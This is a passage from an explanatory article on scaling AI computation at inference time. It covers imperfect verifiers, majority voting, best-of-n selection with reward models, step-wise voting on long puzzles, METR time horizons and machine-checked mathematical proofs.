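where s = pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. For the weaker model, 100 attempts lead to a right submission about 44% of the time, although coverage is 63%. A thousand attempts raise coverage to nearly 100% and right submissions to only 50%. For that model to reach 99%, the verifier would have to accept just one wrong attempt in 10,000. Weak models need much stricter verifiers than strong ones do.

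Real software tests sometimes accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same fix. With 250 attempts per issue, a wrong fix has 250 chances to pass such tests by luck, though excluding these issues barely changed their results. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution known to be correct. Rejecting a correct solution is usually less serious when each attempt takes little compute, since a later correct attempt may pass.

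### When software tests miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much false positives limit repeated sampling. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises for which other researchers had later written much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the thorough tests determined whether an accepted program was correct. They examined at least 200 attempts per model for each HumanEval exercise and at least 50 for each MBPP exercise.

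Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the thorough ones if they came from weaker models. In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

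On HumanEval, Iyengar finds that wrong programs from a weak model are less likely to pass the tests than those from a stronger one. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, the figure is 97%.

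Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile when false positives do harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for accepting a wrong one, and ignored the price of computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

The best number of attempts is finite because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and accepted programs are less accurate on hard tasks. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is right, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so accepted programs are 96% accurate on easy tasks but only 37% accurate on hard ones. Before the first attempt, the chance that the task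 is hard is 42%. One rejection raises it to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a second attempt still does more good than harm on average, but a third does not.

In practice, the false-positive rate rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The Code Llama models can therefore make more attempts before the harm outweighs the benefit, especially when the penalty is low. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. They tested only short exercises, and their newest models date from 2024, so the ceilings they measured are a poor guide to systems of late 2026. The arithmetic of accepted answers applies to newer models, but anyone using it has to measure p and f again for each model and set of tests.

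### Majority voting

Many questions come with no tests. A common substitute is majority voting, in which the user draws many answers and takes the most frequent one. If a model is right 60% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 2%.

Voting can succeed with a p well below 50% if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, as can happen when the wrong answers are scattered. Bay and Yearick show that more votes make the model's most common answer win more reliably, whether or not it is right. Rare right answers therefore raise coverage without changing which answer wins. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but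 the best result from voting or a learned score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Agreement among attempts may be less informative for newer models that reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off and compared 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident did not beat a plain vote by a statistically reliable margin in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

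*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that varying the instructions, for example by having one attempt start from small cases and another work backwards, did not solve the problem of correlated errors in competition mathematics. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts were worth only 2.6 independent votes. The competition also had a time limit, so more attempts meant less time for each, and one model's score fell from 31 with eight attempts to 26 with 32 attempts.

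### Choosing by a learned score

In best-of-n selection, one model generates n answers, a second model scores them, and the user takes the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Because the reward model is imperfect, the highest-scoring answer may be one that it overrates.

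Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues then chose the best of n answers according to a small model and looked up what the large one thought of the choice. As n increased, this true score first rose and then fell, following

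true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit of selection, and β is the rate at which the small model's errors reduce that benefit. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. The gain declines slowly after its peak because d grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000.

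Random scoring errors alone would not explain the fall. If the errors were simple noise with no connection to quality, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, and the gain would only slow down. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the reversal to the extremes. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few answers, the averages decide the contest, and right answers usually score higher on average. With many answers, the group whose scores vary more produces the higher maximum. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves and the wrong answers vary more, the wrong side catches up at around

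n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.4, the top-scoring wrong answer catches up with the top-scoring right one at about 23 answers. If it is 1.3, this happens at about 260. Yano and colleagues estimate the score distributions of the two groups from the scores alone and stop sampling before a wrong answer is likely to score highest. Their method assumes that the higher-scoring group is the right one.

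More training data improves the scorer, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, once there were about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covered a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gain grows in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that range, the data grow 500-fold but this square root increases by only 40%.

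The useful number of answers is often small. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the typical accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth answer. Finding the right number for a new task can take more computation than using it. On 100 questions, a standard statistical design needs 192,000 answers to estimate the whole curve, up to 64 attempts, to within three points. Sarkar and Baichoo reduced this to about 79,000.

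### Discarding unfinished solutions

A program can also score solutions while the model is still writing them, as a chess program scores positions in an unfinished game. It generates several versions of the next step, keeps those that an evaluation function rates highest, and extends them. This should save the computation that plain sampling uses to finish hopeless solutions.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with plain sampling on school and competition mathematics, using two models with 7 billion parameters and two kinds of learned evaluation function. When each approach produced one finished solution, guided search was clearly better, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. With 32 finished solutions, its coverage was about 5 to 30 points lower than that of plain sampling. This shortfall was generally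 larger on harder problems, where guidance should help most.

Yu and colleagues examined the failures of one kind of guided search. In 77% to 89% of them, the model had produced a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the evaluation function ranked it too low for the search to keep it. Plain sampling cannot lose a solution this way, because it finishes every attempt. A search that can return to partial solutions it has set aside, as AlphaZero's does, would be less prone to this error but would need more computation. The result comes from small models and a simple search method, so it does not rule out guided search in general.

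### Can computation improve the verifier?

If selection is the bottleneck, some of the computation can be used to improve selection. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect scorers, including reward models and language models asked to judge an answer. Treating all scorers equally works badly because some are much less accurate than others, so Weaver estimates the accuracy of each. It does this mainly from how often they agree, since two accurate scorers with unrelated errors will agree more often than two inaccurate ones. Weaver needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often the model generating the answers is right.

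Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They also tested o3-mini, a model OpenAI had trained to reason.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote among 100 | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Equal-weight average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
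| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |
| One answer from o3-mini | 86.7% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between majority voting and a perfect choice, using up to 3,300 scores per question, one from each scorer for each answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate the combined score. This model kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

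These results show that extra computation can help choose among candidates as well as produce them. But Weaver relies on its scorers making unrelated errors, and Iyengar's analysis of data released with it casts doubt on that. A third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight AI judges. Choosing answers by Weaver's score still gave 86% to 93% accuracy on those problems, but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A single call to a randomly chosen judge did better on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of these questions, with a newer model supplying the answers. The differences in questions and model may explain some of the gap, but a user could not safely assume the higher figure on a new set of questions.

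Asking the judges repeatedly has equally uneven effects. On the mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more right answers than a single call, but also slightly more wrong ones, so overall success hardly changed. On GPQA, nine calls raised success by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from. Repetition helps when a judge's errors vary from call to call, but it reinforces errors that most judges share.

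The best division of a budget between attempts and checks therefore depends on the task and the number of attempts. When a software agent made just one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified issue, filtering its fixes through an AI judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. A strict judge became useful when the agent could make more attempts.

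Iyengar proposes measuring p, t and f on a small trial set and using them to calculate the best division. In each setting, a version of this method came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. But the trial set needs known correct answers, and for a new kind of problem, someone with the relevant skill may have to supply them before computation can replace that skill.

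### Rebuilding a program from its finished version

Rebuilding an existing program allows a stricter check than a set of software tests. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code. Decompilation works backwards from the machine code to source code that would produce it. In the strictest version of the task, the rebuilt source must compile to the same bytes as the original. A candidate that behaves differently on one rare input fails, so f is practically zero. A model that is seldom right can therefore still deliver reliable results if it makes enough attempts. Proof checkers give mathematicians a similar advantage.

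By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that had taken teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original. According to 404 Media, the community site decomp.dev announced that month that it would close, saying AI had broken the social side of the work.

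An exact match proves that the code does the same thing as the original, but not that a person can read it. Clear names and a sensible structure leave little or no trace in the machine code, so a person still has to judge them. The check is also possible only because the game's developers have already done the skilled work of deciding what the program should do and building it. Someone writing a new game has no finished version to compare it with and must rely on tests, players and their own judgement.

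## When do longer reasoning and smaller steps help?

Repeated sampling is parallel computation. Each attempt starts from the original problem and doesn't depend on the others, so a thousand computers can make a thousand attempts at once. In serial computation, such as long division, each step uses the result of the one before, so extra computers do little to speed it up. A language model computes serially when it writes out its reasoning before answering, or when it edits a program, runs it and edits it again. Some problems require serial steps, but one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong.

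### What a network cannot do in one pass

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred. Each layer processes the whole text at once but works from the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each building on the one before, the model can take before it writes the next token.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list swaps two of them. A model that must give the final order immediately cannot follow the list one swap at a time if there are more swaps than the model has layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each pass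 through the network has to handle only one swap, because the model can read the previous result from the text.

Two papers from 2024 prove results about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in T written steps anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal show that extra steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but that the model can track the cups if the number grows in proportion to the length. These proofs concern what a network could compute with the right settings, which training may not find. For the usual mathematical description of a transformer, the claim that a single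 pass is not enough also depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits.

Parallel attempts are a poor substitute for sequential steps. After a series of swaps, five cups can be in any of 120 orders. A set of 1,000 random guesses would almost certainly include the right order, but identifying it would still require following the swaps. Yuxi Liu, Konpat Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many important problems also require sequential steps, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequences of decisions, and that more parallel computation alone will not solve them. How far this holds in practice depends on how often an approximate shortcut is good enough.

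The tests at the UK's AI Security Institute fit this distinction. McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed budget for one long run with dividing it among several shorter, independent ones. Independent runs worked best on medical questions and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answered without tools. They worked least well on tasks where the model used tools and built on its earlier work, such as repairing software.

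### Training on checked solutions

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. People don't have to write out the reasoning. If checking an intermediate result leads to right answers more often, the model will check more often.

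A common version compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If two of eight solutions are right and each gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so the right solutions score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that discards problems for this reason. Which problems are too easy or too hard to be useful depends on the model.

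Developers can also train a model to copy correct solutions written by people or by a stronger model. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that checking scales better than copying under certain conditions. They score a model by how much of its token budget is left when it reaches the right answer. With n training examples and a budget of H tokens, the shortfall from the best comparable model is roughly proportional to

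H/√n for copying, in the worst case, and H/n for a simple method with a verifier

If the amount of data n grows in proportion to the budget H, the first shortfall grows with √H while the second stays about constant. Quadrupling both the data and the budget therefore doubles the gap.

The proof assumes that the starting model's correct solutions vary, for example in length, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing a better-than-average one. A model trained by copying then imitates both roundabout and direct solutions, whereas a verifier can show which to prefer. If the correct solutions were all much alike, copying would do well. Setlur and colleagues found that correct solutions did vary in this way in the models they examined, and verification also outperformed copying in their experiments on mathematics problems.

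Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models often solved more when given hundreds of attempts.

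For example, suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

In one reply, *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), objected to counting only final answers, because hundreds of attempts give a base model many chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When the researchers counted only solutions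 with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. These results suggest that short training on familiar problems mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and that longer and more varied training can add new ones. In 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues still considered the first effect possible.

### How errors accumulate

Even if training only made existing solutions more likely, it could turn a hopeless long task into a feasible one. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes s steps without an error with probability

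pˢ

A model that is 90% accurate per step has less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance of completing 1,000 steps, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 37%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. For example, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

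Even at 99.9% accuracy per step, the model would make about 1,000 errors over a million steps. Voting on every step can prevent most of them. With three votes per step, the majority is wrong only if at least two votes are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of completing a million steps without an error is therefore about 5%. With five votes, at least three must be wrong, which happens about once in 100 million steps, and the chance of no error rises to 99%. These figures assume that the votes err independently.

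### Did reasoning models fail at the Towers of Hanoi?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, drew wide attention to reasoning models' failures on long tasks. It tested the models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with a few more their success rate fell to zero. Giving them the strategy for solving the puzzle barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

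In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, objected to the design. Writing out every move of the larger puzzles could exceed the models' maximum answer length. Some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures. Lawsen also reported that the same models could write a short program that printed the complete solution to the Towers of Hanoi.

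The scoring also made the decline look like a sudden loss of ability, because a single wrong move counted as failure. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time, but the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 0.003% of the time. Such a result shows that the model is unreliable over long sequences, but not that it fails to understand the larger puzzle.

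### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not trained to reason at length. Each call covered only one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position.

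Instead of a fixed number of votes, they kept asking until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. If wrong replies always agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right reply wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate and voting on each step continues until one answer leads by three, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is about 99.9%. Taking the majority of three votes gives only a 5% chance, even though voting to a lead of three takes barely more than three votes per step on average. The difference comes from the few steps where the first votes disagree. Majority voting accepts a two-to-one result on these steps, whereas the other method continues until one answer leads by three. The necessary lead grows slowly with the number of steps. A lead of four would give the same chance of success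 over a billion steps.

The system also discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but bad formatting and excessive length often accompanied mistakes that several replies shared, which voting cannot correct. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without an error.

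Small steps make voting practical because votes help only if they match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move, only 37% of replies would be entirely right, and most of the others would be wrong in different ways. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, total computation would be about 2.7 times as much as with one move per call, and about 22,000 times as much with 10,000 moves per call.

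The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A few numbers describe the whole position, so no call needs a record of earlier moves. Each step has exactly one right move, so a program can count votes by matching identical replies. The moves are about equally easy, and the error rate did not rise as the puzzle grew. Above all, the model did not have to find the strategy or divide the task into steps, because the researchers did both. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that computation can make an unreliable model carry out a known plan reliably. Meyerson and colleagues also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version of the method that divides the task itself.

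### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

Voting can fail within 200 moves on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on this puzzle, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces on a single row must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the million-step experiment, the models received the strategy and made one move per call.

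The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting raises the error rate on those moves, as it does whenever a model's most common answer is wrong. Each call works only from the position it receives, so later calls cannot undo the mistake.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, collects several votes from the model on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, LEAD has the model continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, then counts how many of these continuations support each move. A wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, and a model that starts one move earlier may get past a position that it gets wrong when it starts there.

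| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | Success with voting on single moves | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

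With GPT-5.2, single-move voting failed completely with 15 pieces of each colour but nearly always succeeded with 16, so task length cannot explain the failures. Voting failed when the puzzle contained a position that GPT-5.2 misjudged. Different models misjudged largely different positions, so combining votes from several models might help. Both OpenAI models ran at a low reasoning setting and without tools. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had this weakness under those conditions, but it might have solved the puzzles with more reasoning or a program.

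The best step size therefore lies between two extremes. Very long steps let errors build up and make votes hard to compare, while very short ones remove context that might help the model notice a mistake. Finding the best size for a task without a known solution takes some skill or further experiments.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make a model worse at a simple question. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect. One task describes an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant details, which are either statements about probabilities or pieces of code, and asks how many fruits there are. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning became longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the details were about probabilities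 and to about 80% when they were code. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

Gema and colleagues either told the model how much to reason, or let it decide and compared the shorter and longer of five answers to the same question. When the model decides, confusion may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, since a confused model tends to write more. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. Opus 4's accuracy also fell when it was told to reason more, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

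The effect varied by model and task. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distractions were code, and models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. In another task, models had to predict grades from several pieces of information. With longer reasoning, some models began to rely on plausible but irrelevant information, but giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

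Later work suggests that models newer than those of 2025 still have this problem. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), which studies more recent reasoning models, distinguishes extra reasoning that is only wasteful from reasoning that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Limiting length saves computation in both cases, and in the second it can also improve accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues, whose main tests covered models released up to March 2026, capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Yet the same models kept improving on several sets of tasks as the total budget grew to millions of tokens, spread over many calls in which they often ran programs and saw the results. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that longer reasoning does not in itself improve results. Extra computation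 helps when it produces different, relevant lines of reasoning and something can reliably judge them.

### How long a task can models complete?

Despite these failures, models have been completing longer and longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this trend by a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is defined as the time a skilled person takes. To estimate the horizon, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time.

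METR's time horizon measures mainly serial work, because each task must be a single piece of work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of a model could divide up the problems. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

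METR (2026) calculates that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Unlike the calls in the million-step experiment, an agent working on software can run its program, see an error message and go back, so one wrong step need not ruin the result.

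A model with a 40-hour time horizon would still fail half the time on tasks that take people 40 hours. If it failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, like the puzzle solver with a constant error rate per move, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. The pattern in METR's data appears less regular. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped mainly on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it always failed resemble the Checkers Jumping positions where voting failed.

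The progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic check that could supply training rewards or correct a long attempt partway through.

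Agents complete everyday research tasks less often than talk of week-long tasks might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messy ones.

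However, the two sets of hours are not directly comparable. People who attempt METR's tasks are new to them, so they take longer than somebody who already knows the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could therefore count as a much longer task by METR's measure. OpenAI's completion rates are also rising quickly. In March, its agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones.

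## How has large-scale computation solved open mathematical problems?

Unlike most intellectual work, mathematics can be checked automatically. Mathematicians may need decades to find a proof, but once somebody has written it in a formal language, a computer can verify every step. A wrong proof wastes only the computation used to produce and check it, so a machine can make many attempts. In 2016 researchers used this approach to settle a puzzle about colouring whole numbers. Ten years later, AI systems helped to prove results as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, although people still chose much of the direction.

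### What a proof checker settles

Each step in a formal proof applies a fixed logical rule to statements established in earlier steps. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are ten reasonable options at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, but checking a given sequence takes only 30 steps.

Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s for verifying software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. False positives are therefore much rarer than with software tests.

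Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the intended problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* stresses. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0 for convenience, so if someone forgets to exclude division by zero, the formal statement may be provable for an irrelevant reason. Someone also has to check which axioms the proof uses, since anyone could "prove" a conjecture by adding it as an axiom.

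Agreed definitions reduce the first risk. Loeffler and Stoll added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). They did this before anybody had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make a proof work.

Until recently, translating a major theorem into Lean took teams of volunteers, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Preparing a proof for Lean's mechanical checker was skilled work. For the prime number theorem, organisers mapped all the intermediate statements, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers proving them one at a time in their spare time at weekends.

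### A proof of 200 terabytes

In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved an open problem almost entirely by computation. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers a, b and c where a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

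Heule and colleagues turned this into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a whole list of conditions at once. They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple adds two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, these are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅)

The condition on the left prevents the three numbers in a triple from all being blue, and the one on the right prevents them from all being red. The whole numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, which gives 18,944 conditions.

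There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, so no computer could try them all. A satisfiability solver chooses colours for a few numbers and works out the consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When a number would have to be both red and blue, the solver rejects every colouring that contains those choices and records a new condition to avoid repeating the conflict.

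To share the work among many processors, Heule and colleagues first ran a program that looked for numbers whose colour would most affect the rest of the problem. The program fixed the colours of these numbers in different combinations, which split the problem into a million smaller ones that ordinary solvers could handle independently. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores, equivalent to more than four years on a single core. The researchers still needed skill to make the computation practical, because it depended on splitting rules they had designed for this problem.

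A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and anyone can check it triple by triple, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof that none exists records everything the solvers ruled out and takes up almost 200 terabytes. A separate program checked it, and Heule and colleagues published a compressed 68-gigabyte version from which others can rebuild it. The proof establishes that 7,825 is the limit, but it doesn't contain an explanation that a person could remember.

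This method worked because a question about infinitely many numbers could be settled by checking finitely many. If a finite stretch of numbers has no valid colouring, the whole sequence has none. Most open problems cannot be settled by checking a finite list of cases, so a program has to search among possible proofs.

### AlphaProof's search

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean much as AlphaZero searches for moves in chess (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran et al., *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, 2025). A position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a Lean command, such as one to use induction. AlphaProof's neural network guides the search by suggesting commands and estimating how many more steps the proof needs.

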